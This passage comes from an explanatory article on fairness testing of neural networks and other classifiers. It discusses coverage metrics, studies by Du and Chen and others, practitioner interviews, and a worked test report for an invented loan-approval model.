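Tests can reach full neuron coverage without revealing discrimination, as FairQuant's small hiring network, described earlier, shows. A man with an interview score of 1 and five years of experience gives its two hidden neurons outputs of 8.5 and 2.5, so this one test reaches 100% coverage at a threshold of zero. The network rejects both him and his female counterpart, so the test reveals no discrimination, even though 20% of the domain is discriminatory. Coverage and surprise can miss discrimination because they describe single inputs, and detecting it requires comparing the network's decisions on two.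 Both also work only on neural networks whose internals the tester can access.

Some metrics have a more basic defect as stopping rules. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that such a metric should never fall when the tester adds tests, should not depend on their order, and should have a known maximum. Neural Coverage, a newer metric they examined, is based on how widely neuron outputs vary, so adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The metric's designers proposed ignoring tests that lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests, varying by up to 10.42% in the experiments. The metric also has no maximum, so testers cannot tell from the score when they have tested enough.

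### How the model's training changes the result

The largest study of adequacy metrics in fairness testing also asked whether comparisons between generators hold up when the tested model changes. Du and Chen (2024), in *Contexts Matter*, reviewed 53 papers and found that 41 fixed all three of the conditions they considered important, usually at ideal settings:

- Hyperparameters are the settings of the network and its training, such as the number of layers and the learning rate. Most papers assume that someone has tuned them for accuracy.
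- Selection bias is a skewed mix of people in the training data, for example too few women among the approved applicants.
- Label bias is a skew in the recorded outcomes themselves.

Du and Chen varied three conditions one at a time, with ten settings for each, and compared the results with a baseline that had tuned hyperparameters and neither bias. They ran Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG on 12 tabular datasets, with a budget of 1,000 and 30 repeats. Five adequacy metrics guided the searches: neuron coverage, its two variants that count activations outside the training range, and the two versions of surprise. Each metric had two outcomes, its score and the share of discriminatory inputs found under it, which makes 10,800 cases (12 datasets × 3 search methods × 3 conditions × 10 settings × 10 outcomes).

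The table shows how many of the 36 combinations of dataset and generator ranked better than the baseline.

| Condition varied | Better adequacy scores | Higher share of discriminatory inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters not tuned | At most 7 | 15 |
| Selection bias | 29 | 22 |
| Label bias | 33 | 23 |

Biased data usually made the search more productive, and untuned hyperparameters usually made it less productive. Du and Chen attribute this to the "landscape" of adequacy scores that the generators try to maximize. Bias made the landscape smoother and a better guide to the best inputs, while untuned settings made it a worse guide. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, which is that a model trained on biased data probably discriminates more, so any search would find more discriminatory inputs. Du and Chen report the share of generated inputs that are discriminatory, but without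 a rate from uniform sampling, the two explanations are hard to separate.

The ranking of the generators also changed. The table shows their average ranks on German Credit by share of discriminatory inputs, where a lower rank is better.

| Condition | Aequitas | ADF | EIDIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Hyperparameters not tuned | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Selection bias | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
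| Label bias | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

EIDIG was the best of the three on the baseline and the worst under label bias. Results also differed among the ten settings of a single condition. For the share of discriminatory inputs, these differences were statistically significant in all 180 combinations of dataset, generator and metric that each condition allowed. Ranks and significance tests don't measure how large the differences were, but these results still make a published ranking a poor guide to which generator will do best on a tester's own model.

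### Whether adequacy metrics track discrimination

In early trials, Du and Chen found up to about 20% more discriminatory inputs by searching for higher adequacy than by searching for discrimination directly. This is probably because an adequacy score, like DICE's measure, changes gradually.

A metric that guides the search well may still be a poor stopping rule, and the metrics' correlations with the share of discriminatory inputs were inconsistent. Most metrics were only weakly related to the share when only hyperparameters varied. When the data were biased, the relationships were mostly moderate to strong, but some were positive and others negative. Neuron coverage and both kinds of surprise generally rose with the share, but Du and Chen call the two metrics based on values outside the training range misleading.

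That last conclusion depends on Du and Chen's choice to count low scores on those two metrics as better. They reversed the scores' signs before calculating the correlations. If that was the only change, the negative correlations mean that tests which pushed neurons outside their usual range were more often discriminatory.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Correlations Between Deep Neural Network Fairness and Neuron Coverage Criteria*, found only limited correlation between coverage and fairness across seven coverage criteria, five networks and nine datasets, and even less after attempts to make the models fairer. They warn testers against pursuing higher coverage blindly. In *人工智能模型的公平性测试*, a Chinese seminar summary of the study, 刘 (2025) describes the correlations as weak and, if anything, slightly negative, and notes that several coverage scores rose as the test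 set grew while most fairness measures barely moved. Rising coverage may therefore show only that the tester has run more tests. However, four of the study's six fairness measures compare groups, so its results bear less directly on discriminatory inputs than Du and Chen's do.

Metrics that compare the two members of a pair look more promising. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics*, select neurons whose reaction to a change of race or sex differs between fair and unfair pairs, then measure how similarly those neurons respond to the two images in a pair. The scores correlated strongly with fairness, but the tests used photographs of faces rather than tabular data.

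For tabular data, a tester can measure coverage of the inputs instead. The survey by Chen, Zhang and colleagues describes a method based on t-way testing, in which every combination of values for any t attributes appears in at least one test. Ten attributes with five values each have 9.8 million full combinations but only 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of values, and one test covers 45 of those pairs. The method works for any model and shows which pairs are untested. Covering a pair does not show that the model is fair on it, and a test set that covers every pair can still miss a flaw that appears only when three attributes take particular values.

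### What practitioners report

Developers outside research seldom reach the point of choosing between these rules. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 22 people at a South American software company with 1,200 employees. Nine were data scientists, four were testers, and the rest were designers, programmers, a researcher and a manager. They worked on sign-language translation, models for the energy industry, language models in education, and face recognition.

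The interviews took place in June and July 2024 and lasted 15 to 25 minutes. The language model GPT-4 Omni picked out and labelled relevant passages. The researchers checked a fifth of the extracted quotations against the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes by hand.

Most of the testing was improvised. Teams balanced their training data, tried varied inputs and looked at accuracy or recall, and data scientists did most of this work, with little involvement from testers. The interviewees described five obstacles:

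- datasets with too few people from some groups
- pressure to release quickly
- a lack of specialised tools and clear metrics
- teams with little diversity or training in fairness
- models whose behaviour they could not explain

Evidence from one company cannot establish how common these obstacles are, and none of its four projects involved lending. But other work supports the complaint about tools. Nguyen (2024), in *From Literature to Practice*, examined 41 fairness testing tools and found that most were hard to use, poorly documented and difficult to configure. *Bita* (2025) also reports broken dependencies and a heavy reliance on benchmark datasets. In an interview study, *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), only three participants reported using explicit fairness metrics. A test report therefore has to be clear to readers who have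 never run a test generator.

### A test report for an invented loan classifier

Suppose a lender asks for a test of a model that approves personal loans. In the report below, a "profile" is one combination of non-protected values. Each profile has eight versions, one for each combination of sex and age band, and the tester queries all eight. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
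| Model | Boosted trees with tuned hyperparameters, trained on five years of applications |
| Pair definition | Change sex, age band (under 30, 30–44, 45–59, 60 or over) or both, and keep everything else fixed |
| Input domain | Income $1,000–200,000, debt $0–49,000 and loan $1,000–40,000, in steps of $1,000; 8 job types; 3 housing types. This gives 9.6 million profiles, or 76.8 million inputs |
| Stopping rule | 100,000 queries, fixed in advance |
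| Queries spent | Random sample 40,000; real applications 16,000; generator 40,000; subgroup check 4,000 |
| Rule for duplicates | A profile counts once, however many versions or visits it has |
| Random sample | 60 of 5,000 profiles discriminatory: 1.2% (0.9% to 1.5%) |
| Real applications | 80 of 2,000 recent applicants: 4.0% (3.2% to 5.0%). The model refused 52 of the 80 but approved another version of them |
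| Generator's seeds | 50 recent applications, chosen at random |
| Generator's finds | 2,100 distinct profiles: 1,950 self-employed renters, 110 public-sector homeowners asking for more than $35,000, and 40 others |
| Subgroup affected | Self-employed renters: 90 of 500 new random profiles, 18% (15% to 22%). In 84 of the 90, the model refused both versions aged 60 or over and approved all the younger ones |
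| Regions not searched | The generator tested no incomes above $120,000. No test covered incomes above $200,000, missing values, or proxies such as postcode |

A lender concerned about its customers should look first at the 4.0%, because it applies to applicants like the recent ones, while the 1.2% covers the whole input domain.

The tester identified the subgroup from the random sample, in which 41 of the 210 profiles of self-employed renters were discriminatory, compared with 19 of the other 4,790 profiles. Because the tester picked this group after seeing the results, chance may have inflated its rate, so the tester reports the rate from 500 new draws.

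The generator's finds are reported separately because they don't measure rates, but they can reveal discrimination that the random sample missed. That sample included only 26 public-sector homeowners asking for more than $35,000, and the test found no discrimination among them. With so few draws, the true rate in that group could still be as high as 11%. The generator proved that the model does discriminate there, so the next test should sample the group directly.

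The generator produced no profiles with incomes above $120,000, but 2,000 of the random profiles were in that range, and none was discriminatory. The rate of discrimination there is therefore probably below 0.15%, and the lender can treat that range differently from regions that no test covered.

The tester can also estimate how likely further sampling is to reveal new kinds of failure. Dividing profiles by job, housing and four bands of loan size gives 96 kinds. The 60 hits in the random sample belong to 14 of them, and 6 kinds appear only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next draw is a hit of a new kind is 6/5,000, or 0.12%. Since 1.2% of draws are hits, about one in ten further hits would be of a new kind. The run ended when the budget ran out, probably before the tester had seen every kind of failure.

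Now suppose the lender receives only the generator's own total of 22,400 discriminatory inputs. The generator checked 5,000 candidates, got 2,800 hits, and counted all eight versions of each hit. Of those hits, 700 were repeats of profiles it had already found. The other 2,100 are the profiles in the report, and 93% of them belong to one subgroup. Dividing 22,400 by the 40,000 queries gives 56%, which a reader could easily mistake for the share of applicants the model treats unequally. It is 14 times the rate among real applicants. The total also doesn't show who gets the worse decision or how severe the difference is.

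The total could mislead the lender again after a repair. Suppose the lender retrains the model, and the same generator with the same seeds and budget now reports 5,600 discriminatory inputs, three-quarters fewer than before. But a new random sample finds 57 discriminatory profiles in 5,000, a rate of 1.1%, which is well within the sampling error of the original 1.2%. The retraining mostly moved the discrimination away from the 50 seeds, to inputs the generator was less likely to find.
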